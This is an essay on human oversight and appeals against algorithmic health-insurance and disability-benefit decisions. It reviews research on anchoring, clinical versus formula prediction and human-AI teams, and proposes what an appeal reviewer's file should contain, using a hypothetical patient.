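*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee algorithms. Green argues that most research finds people unable to do this job reliably, and that requiring it can therefore do harm. A government can point to the human overseer to justify using a tool it could not otherwise defend. When the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error. Australia's health department came close to blaming assessors in this way when it answered complaints about its aged care algorithm by saying that the algorithm relies on what they document.

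Green would still allow algorithms and human oversight, but he wants an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all and give evidence that the oversight it proposes works. The agency could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval.

One reply is that his evidence concerns badly designed oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges the criticism that oversight may serve to legitimise imperfect systems, but asks under what conditions oversight reduces risk. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) sets out four requirements for an effective overseer:

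- the power to change what happens (causal power);
- enough understanding of the system and the case (epistemic access);
- the self-control to act on that understanding;
- a real intention to do the job (fitting intentions).

On this view, Cigna's batch signatures and Australia's locked funding levels say little about what a reviewer could achieve under better conditions.

The experiments partly support each side. Bad working conditions cannot fully explain the problem, because planted errors lowered doctors' scores in Qazi and colleagues' trial even though the doctors could choose any answer, had an average of more than 12 minutes per case and could consult other medical resources. But Green's claim that people cannot do the job is too broad, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses far more often with one format than with another, and warnings improved doctors' scores. The design of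 the oversight makes a difference, though reviewers have not come close to catching every error under any design tested so far.

Green's demand for evidence still holds despite this objection, and people who believe in better design have good reason to accept it. An insurer that says its doctors can catch the software's mistakes can test those doctors on cases with known errors before relying on them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) cautions that such testing is difficult because legal requirements for oversight are hard to turn into measurable criteria.

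The experiments cannot settle whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems, because that depends on what governments and companies do with the rules. The rules already have one perverse effect in Europe, where the human involvement that takes a decision outside Article 22 can also weaken a patient's legal claim to an explanation, as Ankolekar notes in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*. If the doctor who made the decision simply deferred to the software, any explanation the patient receives may only repeat the software's conclusion.

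### What carries over to appeals

Green's critique covers people who judge a case when the algorithm produces its result, before a decision is made. Nearly all the experiments with clinicians also study first decisions. An appeal reviewer, however, starts with a decision already on file and a claimant who says it is wrong.

The most direct evidence on reviewers who know an earlier opinion comes from a trial that involved no AI. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues, 2022) studied specialists who diagnose skin biopsies under a microscope. According to Healio (2022), 149 pathologists made 5,322 interpretations of biopsies from 90 patients. They first diagnosed the cases with no earlier opinion. More than a year later, they received the same cases with another specialist's diagnosis.

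Pathologists who saw an earlier diagnosis shifted towards it, whether it was more or less severe than their own had been, and some changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. This happened even to pathologists who had said that earlier opinions did not influence them at all. Most participants preferred to know the first diagnosis, but Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022) quotes the researchers' advice to hide it from anyone who is supposed to give an independent opinion.

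The rule for American employer health plans requires a fresh review on appeal, in which the reviewer must not defer to the original denial. But a reviewer who knows about the denial may still lean towards it, even while sincerely trying to follow the rule.

In an AI-assisted denial, the earlier opinion may also look stronger than it is. Mrs Dunn's appeal reviewer would see that the software predicted 14 days and that a doctor agreed. But if the doctor agreed only because of the prediction, the file contains just one independent opinion.

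An appeal also lets the claimant tell the reviewer where to look, which should help. If Mrs Dunn's daughter writes that the insurer overlooked a fall on day 12, the reviewer can check that claim in a minute, which is much easier than reassessing a whole prediction. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians nearly always resisted wrong answers when they judged the supporting evidence to be poor, and a good appeal letter is meant to show the reviewer that the evidence is poor. This helps only if the claimant knows what went wrong, and often she does not. A confident letter could also mislead a reviewer into reversing a correct decision, since people can anchor on a claimant's account too.

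An appeal reviewer also has more reason to expect errors. The trials contained far more mistakes than ordinary practice, as critics rightly object, but appealed decisions are unusual too. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about four in five of them in 2024. A reviewer who knows this might be more sceptical than the doctors in the trials, most of whom had little reason to suspect the advice.

The evidence on these points is thin. In the study by Elmore and colleagues, no claimant disputed the first diagnosis, and AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* reports that the test setting may have changed how much that diagnosis influenced the pathologists. None of the trials described here combined a software assessment, a colleague's approval and a claimant's objection. An insurer or agency could run such a trial with old appeals by giving some reviewers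 the whole file and others the same file without the earlier answers, then comparing how many known errors each group found.

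## Does a human reviewer decide better than the algorithm?

A reviewer who overrules the algorithm can also do harm by replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Critics of human override argue that a good statistical rule predicts at least as well as an expert and treats like cases alike, and that people who are free to correct its results usually make them worse.

### Clinicians against formulas

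The evidence for this view goes back to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. For each one he counted how many of 21 factors, such as the nature of the crime, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail.

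In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book that gathered about 20 studies comparing human judgement with mechanical methods of prediction. A mechanical method is any procedure that always turns the same data into the same prediction, from a single cutoff to a computer program. Four decades later, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reported on 136 such studies of health and human behaviour. Grove and Meehl counted one side as better only if the gap was at least roughly as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The mechanical method did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. Experience and training made little difference to how well the clinicians did.

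In most of these studies the clinicians had more information than the formula. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted new students' college grades after interviewing them and reading their personality scores and an eight-page personal form. An equation that used only an aptitude score and school grades did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. This suggests that reading the whole file may not be enough to make a reviewer decide better than an algorithm.

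On average, formulas predict modestly better than people. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites a survey of studies in psychology, medicine, forensics and finance that put the advantage at about an eighth of a standard deviation. These studies checked each formula's predictions against some measure of the right answer, so they don't support relying on an insurer's program that nobody has checked in that way.

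Clinicians often object that they use both methods. Grove and Meehl reply that this is no help when the two disagree. If the software predicts 14 days and a doctor predicts 25, Mrs Dunn's insurer must still decide whether to pay for day 15. Another objection is that averages are irrelevant to a unique patient. Grove and Meehl ask how a patient would react if a doctor recommended an operation but refused, for that reason, to say how often it works. They are right that an average is evidence about Mrs Dunn too, but, as they acknowledge, it is hard to choose which group to average over. The average stay for women of 82 who have had a hip operation will differ from the average for those who have also fallen during rehabilitation.

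### Inconsistent judges

A formula gives identical patients the same answer, whereas two doctors, or the same doctor on different days, may give different ones. Australia's health department used this argument to justify taking discretion away from its assessors.

To measure how much inconsistency reduces accuracy, researchers have fitted a formula to one person's past judgements and checked whether it predicts better than that person. If it does, the person probably had a reasonable rule but applied it unevenly. The gains vary between studies. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* lists one in which 15 psychologists and 15 psychiatrists predicted which newly admitted patients would become violent, and formulas fitted to their judgements did slightly better than they did. In another, formulas fitted to 14 students' judgements on a similar task did no better than the students.

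Human reviewers may also tailor their decisions to individual cases less than they appear to. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a British study in which simple decision trees, using only a few facts, accurately reproduced judges' bail decisions. Similarly, an insurer's doctor who looks at little beyond the patient's age and type of operation is following an unpublished and untested rule.

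### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people did about half a standard deviation better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35).

An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, found a similar pattern. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task (g = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One reason is that people discount the machine's advice even when it is right. In an online experiment reported in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022), people were more willing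 to use an algorithm's recommendations if they could adjust them, but their adjustments made the final decisions less accurate.

The averages are a poor guide to any particular system because results varied enormously between experiments. Only 171 of the 1,955 effects in the 2026 analysis come from experiments that tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis leaves out rule-based tools, such as Australia's, and simple predictive models.

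Recent medical experiments show that AI often helps doctors. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 62.3% of consultations without AI and 74.6% with it. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports larger gains after 42 doctors saw a language model's suggestions, from 42% to 69% for mid-career doctors and from 59% to 83% for senior ones. The doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases twice, so some of that gain may come from the second try.

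Fewer experiments measure whether a doctor improves on the AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

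Doctors do better in pooled comparisons. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* covered 83 studies published up to June 2024 and found no significant difference between generative AI and physicians overall. Expert physicians did better than the AI, by 15.8% according to *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?*. The models in those studies are now old, and the studies may be unreliable. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* rated most of the 30 studies it reviewed as having a high risk of bias, mainly because they used cases whose diagnosis was already known.

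These medical studies all test diagnosis, and none tests software that predicts how long a patient will need care. A language model's high score on written cases is therefore no reason to trust the 14-day prediction in Mrs Dunn's file.

### The broken leg

The case against letting humans override the algorithm concerns decisions in general, but appeals are not a random sample of decisions. People appeal when they think something has gone wrong, and they often know a fact that the software did not have.

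Meehl himself described when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. The formula may be excellent, but its designers left out broken legs because they are so rare.

Mrs Dunn's fall, which happened after the software made its prediction, is a fact of this kind. But her case is weaker than the professor's, because a fall does not rule out going home two days later the way a broken leg nearly rules out a trip to the cinema. 14 days might still be right if she tripped over a bag and was walking normally that afternoon, but she may need weeks more if she fell because she cannot yet stand safely. The reviewer therefore has to read what the nurses and therapists wrote after the fall, rather than extend the stay just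 because she fell.

A reviewer who may make exceptions can start to find reasons for them in too many cases. That would help explain why the clinicians in Grove and Meehl's studies gained so little from their extra information. They had many additional facts, most only slightly relevant, and no claimant to tell them which one mattered.

Some evidence suggests that people can use such facts well. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a small study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed an algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they were better at picking out what mattered in additional information about the defendant. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined an American child-abuse hotline whose software sometimes displayed a miscalculated risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. They had other information about the family, and the agency gave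 supervisors full discretion over the decision, as Green notes of the tool used in Allegheny County.

### When review raises accuracy

Both sides can be right, because a model can be more accurate than a human reviewer overall but less accurate on the cases people appeal. In an invented example, a model decides 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. People appeal 100 of the decisions, and the model was right in only 50 of those, which leaves 850 right out of the 900 that nobody appealed. A human reviewer gets 75% of cases right, whether or not anyone has appealed.

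| Who decides | Right among the 900 not appealed | Right among the 100 appealed | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides everything | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| The reviewer decides everything | 675 | 75 | 750 |
| The reviewer decides only the appeals | 850 | 75 | 925 |

The model alone is 90% accurate and the reviewer alone is 75% accurate, but letting the reviewer decide only the appeals raises overall accuracy to 92.5%.

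Human review improves overall accuracy only if the reviewer decides the appealed cases better than the model does. Suppose the model is right in 900 cases overall, including 80 of the 100 that are appealed. A reviewer who is right in 75 of those appeals lowers the total number of correct decisions to 895. If the reviewer acts as a rubber stamp and always agrees with the model, the total stays at 900.

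Published reversal rates do not measure how accurate the model is on appealed cases. To measure that, an organisation would have to give a sample of its appeals to independent experts and compare their answers with those of the model and its own reviewers.

The example also weights all mistakes equally, although in health insurance some are usually worse than others. A wrong denial may send Mrs Dunn home before she can stand safely, while a wrong approval makes the insurer pay for a few more days of care. A reviewer who is slightly less accurate than the model but makes fewer wrong denials could therefore be worth having. Appeals cannot correct wrong approvals, since patients have no reason to dispute them, and even a perfect reviewer cannot correct the 50 errors that nobody appealed.

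### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Some people would want a human reviewer even if the machine were more accurate. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analyses public submissions on how people should be able to contest algorithmic decisions, and describes the argument that human review upholds a person's dignity. Someone about to lose her care may reasonably want to explain her situation to a person who can understand what that loss would mean.

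Being able to speak to a person does not guarantee a hearing, though. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* reports what people in the United States and India said about applying for public services and appealing refusals. Some were afraid to contest a decision at all, and others lacked the legal knowledge to do it. The findings cast doubt on the assumption that human review is enough to hold an algorithmic system to account.

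A human reviewer can also answer for the decision. A claimant, a court or a regulator can ask a doctor why she discounted a fall, and she can admit that she was wrong. Software cannot take responsibility in that way, but the organisation that uses it can. This is a reason to have a named human reviewer only if that reviewer has real power over the result.

The third reason concerns values. Suppose another week in the facility would reduce Mrs Dunn's risk of a second fall from 20% to 15%. Those percentages can be estimated from data, but someone has to judge whether the reduction is worth the cost. The appeal reviewer could do so, but a legislature or agency could instead settle the question in a published rule, which is arguably fairer than leaving it to each doctor's conscience. The argument for a reviewer's judgement is strongest in cases that the people who wrote the rule did not foresee.

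### Do people want a human reviewer?

Polls suggest that insured Americans prefer human reviewers, at least for claims. In YouGov's *Are Americans ready to trust AI with their health insurance*, a poll of 1,181 insured adults, most wanted a human involved. A poll of 600 insured adults for Zyter|TruCare (2025), which sells software to insurers, found that 51% trusted a human claims analyst more than AI and 67% worried that AI could deny care unfairly.

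The preference for human decision-makers weakens when people have to choose between specific alternatives. In a survey experiment described in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, participants chose the algorithm 52.2% of the time across a range of everyday decisions. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, 66% preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate human ones, but neither experiment involved people who had just lost their medical cover.

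Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) argue in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* that people tend to want humans to review algorithmic decisions because they see a human reviewer as easier to influence, and so as more likely to give them a favourable result. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Claimants may therefore want human review partly to persuade the reviewer rather than to get a more accurate decision, although persuading a reviewer with a true fact serves both aims.

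Involving a human makes the process seem fairer only in some circumstances. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) found 14 studies comparing human and algorithmic decisions, with mixed results. In one study it covers, human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but people still rated purely human decisions higher. In an experiment on workplace decisions reported in *For Me or Against Me?*, participants who received bad news thought an AI system was fairer than a human manager. This finding is awkward for supporters of human review, because people who appeal have nearly always received bad news.

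The role a human plays may matter more than whether one is involved. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 223 people a scenario in which a city looks for illegal holiday rentals. In one version the AI decided, and in the other it flagged properties and a civil servant decided. Participants rated the second arrangement more able, more benevolent and about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. Two earlier studies, in which the human only supervised the AI, had found no significant difference. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people may see a human as more effective when the human makes the decision, although the studies also differed in other ways.

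These ratings measure what people believe about a process after reading a description of it. A patient who receives a letter signed by a doctor may think the process was fair even if the doctor spent only a second on the case. Perceived fairness is a reason to offer human review, but it doesn't show that the reviewer actually examined the case.

### Could a second machine do the job?

Anyone who accepts Grove and Meehl's conclusion has some reason to consider using a machine for the second review too. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) says that people are often happy for an algorithm to decide about them when it has a practical advantage, and argues that policy should take this into account. *Conceptualising Contestability* also raises a doubt about human reviewers, noting that existing review procedures were built to catch human errors and that few of the submissions asked whether those procedures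 suit algorithmic errors. Solove and Matsumi (2024), by contrast, argue that organisations already rely too eagerly on algorithmic decisions about people.

Speed is the best argument for a machine reviewer. If Mrs Dunn's insurer could enter the fall and rerun a tested model within minutes, she might keep her cover without missing a day, whereas a human review could take weeks.

An insurer that wanted to replace human reviewers with an AI system would need evidence from appealed cases, since high average accuracy across all cases is weak evidence of accuracy on disputed ones. The reviewing system would have to make different mistakes from the system that made the original decision, which is unlikely if both learned from the same past denials. It would also have to consider facts that the form has no field for, including the claimant's own account. None of the studies above tests a machine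 as an appeal reviewer under these conditions.

A second system would need less evidence to justify its use if it could only reverse plainly wrong denials and had to send every other appeal to a person. Its mistakes would cost the insurer money but could not take care away from a patient. However, reviewers might assume that the appeals left to them are weak, as they might with software that approves only the easy requests.

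## What does a reviewer need to see?

A human reviewer improves on software mainly by using facts the software lacked, so the value of her review depends heavily on which facts she receives. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, argues that a clinician needs enough information and opportunity to understand the decision, intervene in it and reverse it, and that being present is not enough. In a full-context review, the reviewer has the whole relevant record, the claimant's account, and the software's inputs and output.

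### The full-context file

Each item in the file can expose a different kind of error.

| Item | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| The complete record, including free-text notes | A fact that nobody turned into a code or a form entry |
| The treating clinician's reasons | A denial that overlooks why the doctor wanted the treatment |
| The claimant's own account | Difficulties that nobody wrote down, or wrote down wrongly |
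| Changes since the assessment | An output that was right on an earlier day |
| Home and family circumstances | A false assumption about how much help the person has |
| The criterion applied | A test stricter than the law or the policy allows |
| The data the software used | Missing, outdated or wrong inputs |
| The software's output and version | A denial letter that misreports the output, or a fault in one version |
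| The software's known weak spots | A prediction for a kind of patient it handles badly |

Codes leave out most of what a clinician wrote. A repaired hip fracture gets the same code whether the patient walks the corridor alone or needs two people to help her stand. The free-text notes would show the difference, but some tools, including Australia's aged care algorithm, don't use them in the calculation.

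The reviewer also needs the full wording of the criterion. If she sees only "not medically necessary", she can't tell whether the insurer applied its policy or a stricter test. She also needs the software's version number, because the vendor may have updated the software since the denial. Rerunning the case on the new version could give a different answer without showing what went wrong the first time.

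Suppose Mrs Dunn's reviewer starts with a coded extract that gives her age, her operation and a walk of 40 metres on day 11. Ending her cover on day 14 looks reasonable. The complete nursing notes add the fall on day 12, which raises doubt but doesn't settle the question. The reviewer then reads a note from day 13, in which a physiotherapist reports that Mrs Dunn can no longer get out of a chair without help and asks for ten more days of daily therapy. If the criterion is whether the patient still needs daily skilled therapy, this note changes the result.

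The list of inputs explains the software's mistake. The software made its prediction on the day Mrs Dunn arrived and nobody updated it, so the reviewer has good reason to give the 14 days little weight. That alone would not prove she needed more care. Her daughter writes that Mrs Dunn had been dizzy since a change of tablets on day 10, which no one at the facility had connected with the fall. This could affect how long she needs to stay. The fact that she lives alone matters if the insurer argues that a therapist could treat her at home. The software's version and known weak spots would probably not change her result, but they could help the insurer find other patients with the same problem.

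### Evidence from British disability appeals

British disability benefits let us compare officials who work largely from a file with tribunals that can question the claimant in person. Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps with the extra costs of a long-term illness or disability. People, not AI, assess the claims. A health professional working for a contractor recommends a score for everyday activities such as washing and preparing food, and a case manager at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) makes the decision. A claimant who disagrees must first ask DWP for an internal review, called a mandatory reconsideration, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal.

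DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows decisions made after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025, with the results of reviews and appeals up to March 2026.

| Stage | Initial decisions | Reviews of existing awards |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reviews that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Appeals in which DWP gave way before the hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Decisions that a tribunal hearing changed in the claimant's favour | 65% | 80% |

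For initial decisions, the tribunal's reversal rate is about four times that of internal review, but the two stages deal with different cases. Only 34% of completed internal reviews led to an appeal, and people who appealed may have had stronger claims than those who didn't. Tribunal hearings overturned 3% of all initial decisions.

DWP also records one reason for each tribunal reversal, taken from the tribunal's decision notice. A minister gave Parliament these unpublished figures in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2024). In the first nine months of 2023, the main reasons were:

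- the tribunal reached a different conclusion on substantially the same facts (56%);
- the claimant or another witness gave convincing oral evidence (37%);
- someone supplied convincing new documents (1%).

The Justice Gap's *50,000 benefit decisions overturned without any new evidence* points out that DWP could have obtained the oral evidence itself. Its totals match the minister's figures for January 2021 to September 2023, so they probably come from the same data and are not independent confirmation.

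The 37% supports giving reviewers the claimant's own account. A form may record that a woman can cook, but a tribunal can ask how often she does it and what happens when she lifts a pan. The 56% suggests that a fuller file is not enough, because in most reversals the tribunal disagreed with DWP about much the same facts. The tribunal is independent of DWP and its panels usually include a doctor, and either of those differences could matter as much as the file. But each case has only one recorded reason, so the claimant's answers may also have influenced some of the 56%.

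Nor does the 1% show that medical letters are useless. Many claimants may already have sent theirs to DWP before the appeal.

In 2019, DWP staff began contacting some claimants earlier, during internal reviews, to collect more evidence. The share of reviews that changed an award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December, but DWP had no comparison group, and the share was back down to 26% in the quarter ending April 2026. (These percentages include decisions made without an assessment, so they aren't comparable with the 16% in the table.) The rise is still some evidence that a phone call can lead to a corrected decision without a hearing.

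Scotland has replaced PIP with Adult Disability Payment, which has broadly similar eligibility rules but no routine assessment. According to the Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review Decision making for Adult Disability Payment* (2026), Scottish claimants request internal reviews about half as often as PIP claimants, and nearly half of those reviews and more than half of concluded appeals end in their favour. Scottish officials may review cases more thoroughly than DWP, or the first decisions may contain more errors. The literature review concludes that the evidence is too limited to choose between such explanations.

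A document can also be missing because each side expected the other to get it. DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026), a study based on 37 interviews, found that some claimants had wrongly assumed DWP would contact their GP. An organisation can avoid this by naming the person responsible for obtaining each item in the file.

In *GS v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, Britain's Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law, found that a panel had made a legal error by not adequately explaining why evidence from the claimant's assessment for another benefit did not persuade it. Another case involved a claimant who had received an earlier award and said that his condition had not improved. A panel that refuses such a person should explain why it now treats similar facts differently. Earlier assessments therefore belong in the file, even though they don't bind the reviewer.

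The law also protects the claimant's chance to speak. In *PD v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2026), the Upper Tribunal held that a panel had acted unfairly by going ahead without a claimant who had asked to take part.

In *KG v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, the Upper Tribunal directed that new evidence must relate to the claimant's circumstances when DWP made the original decision. If the same rule applied to Mrs Dunn, a scan on day 18 showing a fracture from the fall on day 12 could count. A new fall on day 18 would not count, although it might justify a new request for care.

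### When to show the software's answer

An organisation can have a reviewer decide before seeing the software's answer, so that she doesn't anchor on "14 days". Experiments suggest this makes people more independent of the software, but not reliably more accurate.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 dog X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers, then saw the AI's and could revise. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its answers from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who decided first.

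The value of that independence depended on whether the AI was right. The figures below are the radiologists' accuracy on findings that experts rarely disagree about.

| When the radiologist saw the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 96% | 62% |
| After deciding | 94% | 66% |

Deciding first lowered accuracy by two percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by four when the AI was wrong. Taken at face value, this means deciding first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than a third of cases. That error rate would be extraordinary in routine work but is quite possible among appeals. The threshold is very rough, since differences this small could easily be due to chance.

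The radiologists who decided first also tended to stick to their answers. They revised only 70 out of 10,560, and changed their minds in about 5% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. They were less likely to want a colleague's opinion in those cases. On average, the extra step added no time.

A trial with more participants found no overall advantage for either order. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. But the AI alone scored nearly 90%, so the doctors saw little bad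 advice, and an appeal reviewer may see much more.

Hiding a colleague's answer also makes people more independent. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) studied 1.1 million women in England whose mammograms had each been read by two people. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if the computer hid the first decision and in 33.0% if it did not. Disagreements go to a third reader or a group, so a case misses that check if the second reader goes along with the first.

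Hiding the decision made no clear difference to the number of cancers found. Most screening centres either always hid it or never did, so differences between centres may explain part of the result. The hiding was also easy to undo because, as *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes, British reporting systems let second readers reveal the first reader's decision.

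Forensic laboratories have a related practice of revealing evidence in stages. In 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that features in Mayfield's print had influenced what the examiners saw in the blurred print from Madrid. In linear sequential unmasking, an examiner records her analysis of the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's, and must document any later change to that analysis. A case manager can also withhold details such as a confession, which may be true but has no bearing on the fingerprint comparison.

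An appeal cannot hide the earlier decision completely, because the reviewer knows that the claimant lost. It can still hide the software's number and the reasoning behind the denial for a while. The following order seems sensible:

1. The reviewer reads the criterion and the claimant's account of what went wrong.
2. She reads the record, the treating clinician's reasons and the relevant home circumstances.
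3. She saves a provisional answer with reasons, which she cannot later erase.
4. She sees the software's inputs, output, version and weak spots, along with the original decision.
5. She gives a final answer and explains any change, or why she still disagrees with the software.

Mrs Dunn will probably mention the 14 days in her appeal letter, so the reviewer may learn the number early. This is acceptable because the reviewer also learns from the letter where to look. The last step matters because people rarely revise an answer after giving it. If the inputs include a test result the reviewer overlooked, she should have to say how it affects her view.

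This order is an inference from studies that did not involve appeals, so an organisation should measure whether it helps. It can do this by saving reviewers' first answers. The *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* compared clinicians' answers before and after they saw the AI's advice, and found that they rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. In *Painting the black box white* (2022), some doctors reading electrocardiograms gave a diagnosis on their own, could revise it after seeing the AI's, and gave a final one after reading its explanation. An insurer that recorded all three answers could see whether the prediction or the explanation had changed a reviewer's mind.

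### What to leave out

A full-context file should leave out personal information the reviewer doesn't need. European data protection law limits the use of personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, and American health privacy rules apply a similar standard to payment decisions. Mrs Dunn's treatment for depression thirty years ago probably has no bearing on whether she can stand safely, though a similar record could be central to someone else's mental health claim.

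To protect privacy, the organisation should include a document only if it bears on the criterion or on a fact in dispute. Sometimes a conclusion is enough. If Mrs Dunn's daughter is too ill to look after her, the reviewer needs to know that the daughter is unavailable but not her diagnosis. The organisation should give the reviewer and the claimant a list of what it withheld, described in general terms, so that either can ask for more. Otherwise an insurer could cite privacy to leave out inconvenient evidence.

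Trade secrets are a separate obstacle. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, distinguishes systems that are hard to understand because they are complex from those whose owners deliberately keep their workings secret. He argues that people need an impartial second look, with access for reviewers, but not that it must be possible to examine how the system produced every output.

An appeal reviewer needs the inputs and output for this patient, the software version, the criterion, and test results for similar patients. She seldom needs the source code, which few doctors could use. The vendor can require her to keep commercially sensitive material confidential. If the vendor refuses to supply what she needs to check the output, she should give that output no weight and decide on the other evidence. This rule gives insurers a reason to negotiate access before they buy the software.

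A reviewer should get all the relevant documents, along with a one-page guide that gives the criterion, the facts in dispute, and page references to the evidence on both sides. The studies that Grove and Meehl collected suggest that more pages don't necessarily produce better decisions, but cutting the record could remove the decisive page. With the guide, a reviewer who has 300 pages on Mrs Dunn could start with the notes from days 12 to 14 and read further if those leave a question open.

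Some details can prejudice a reviewer without helping her decide. For example, a nurse may have described Mrs Dunn's family as demanding, or the file may list Mrs Dunn's earlier complaints and the cost of each extra day. Someone who will not decide the appeal should, like a forensic case manager, remove details that have no bearing on the criterion and restore them if they become relevant.

That person will face some difficult choices. If Mrs Dunn had been drinking before she fell, this could help explain the fall, but it would be little help in judging whether she could get out of a chair the next day. The detail can probably be left out if the dispute is about her need for therapy, but the reviewer should see it if the dispute is about whether the fall showed that she was physically unsteady.

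### Summaries written by AI

Software can also write a summary of the file, mainly to save staff time. DWP cleared 91,000 internal reviews in the quarter ending April 2026. If a summary saved ten minutes on each, staff would gain about 15,000 hours, which they could spend talking to claimants.

The summary may leave out the fact in dispute. Mrs Dunn's record might mention her operation forty times and her fall twice. A summary that describes a successful operation, good progress and a walk of 40 metres, but omits the fall, could be accurate in every sentence and still lead the reviewer to uphold a wrong denial. Checking the summary's statements against the record would catch false ones but not the omission.

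A summary may also be biased towards the decision under appeal. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the researchers told the AI to analyse each case independently before it considered the doctor's answers. In the transcripts, the doctor's answers appeared to influence its analysis anyway. The researchers noticed this only afterwards and had not designed the trial to test it, but it is a reason to keep the insurer's denial out of the material that the software summarises. The software can still be given the question in dispute and told to find every passage about Mrs Dunn's balance and falls, whichever side it helps.

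A reviewer can use such a summary as an index to the record if each statement links to its source page. She should read the claimant's letter in full and open the original notes on every disputed point. The summary then saves her less time, but she can still skim the parts of the record that nobody disputes.

An insurer can test its summary software on old appeals that were decided by a single fact. It would have the software summarise the original files, then count how often the summaries include that fact. General accuracy is a poor substitute for this test, because the facts that decide appeals are often the unusual ones. A program that keeps 95% of the clinical facts could therefore lose the decisive one in far more than 5% of appeals.

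## How should an appeal run, from notice to remedy?

A reviewer with a complete file can help Mrs Dunn only if she learns of the decision and disputes it while more therapy would still benefit her. Nobody appears to have tested a whole appeal procedure for AI health assessments against an alternative, so the case for each step rests mainly on argument, with some evidence from related fields.

### What the notice should contain

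Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, argue that a bare right to contest a decision is empty if patients cannot find out what to disagree with. They want patients to have a right to effective contestation, and they identify four aspects of an AI diagnosis that a patient might dispute. They then list what the patient needs to know about each aspect, 13 items in all.

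| What the patient may dispute | What the patient needs to know |
|---|---|
| Use of personal data | The types of data; their sources |
| Bias | The training data; who labelled them; what tests for bias the developers ran |
| Performance | How well the system performs; how testers measured this; the key data behind this diagnosis; the alternatives and their probabilities; what would lead to a new decision |
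| Division of labour | What the AI did; what the clinicians did; who is responsible |

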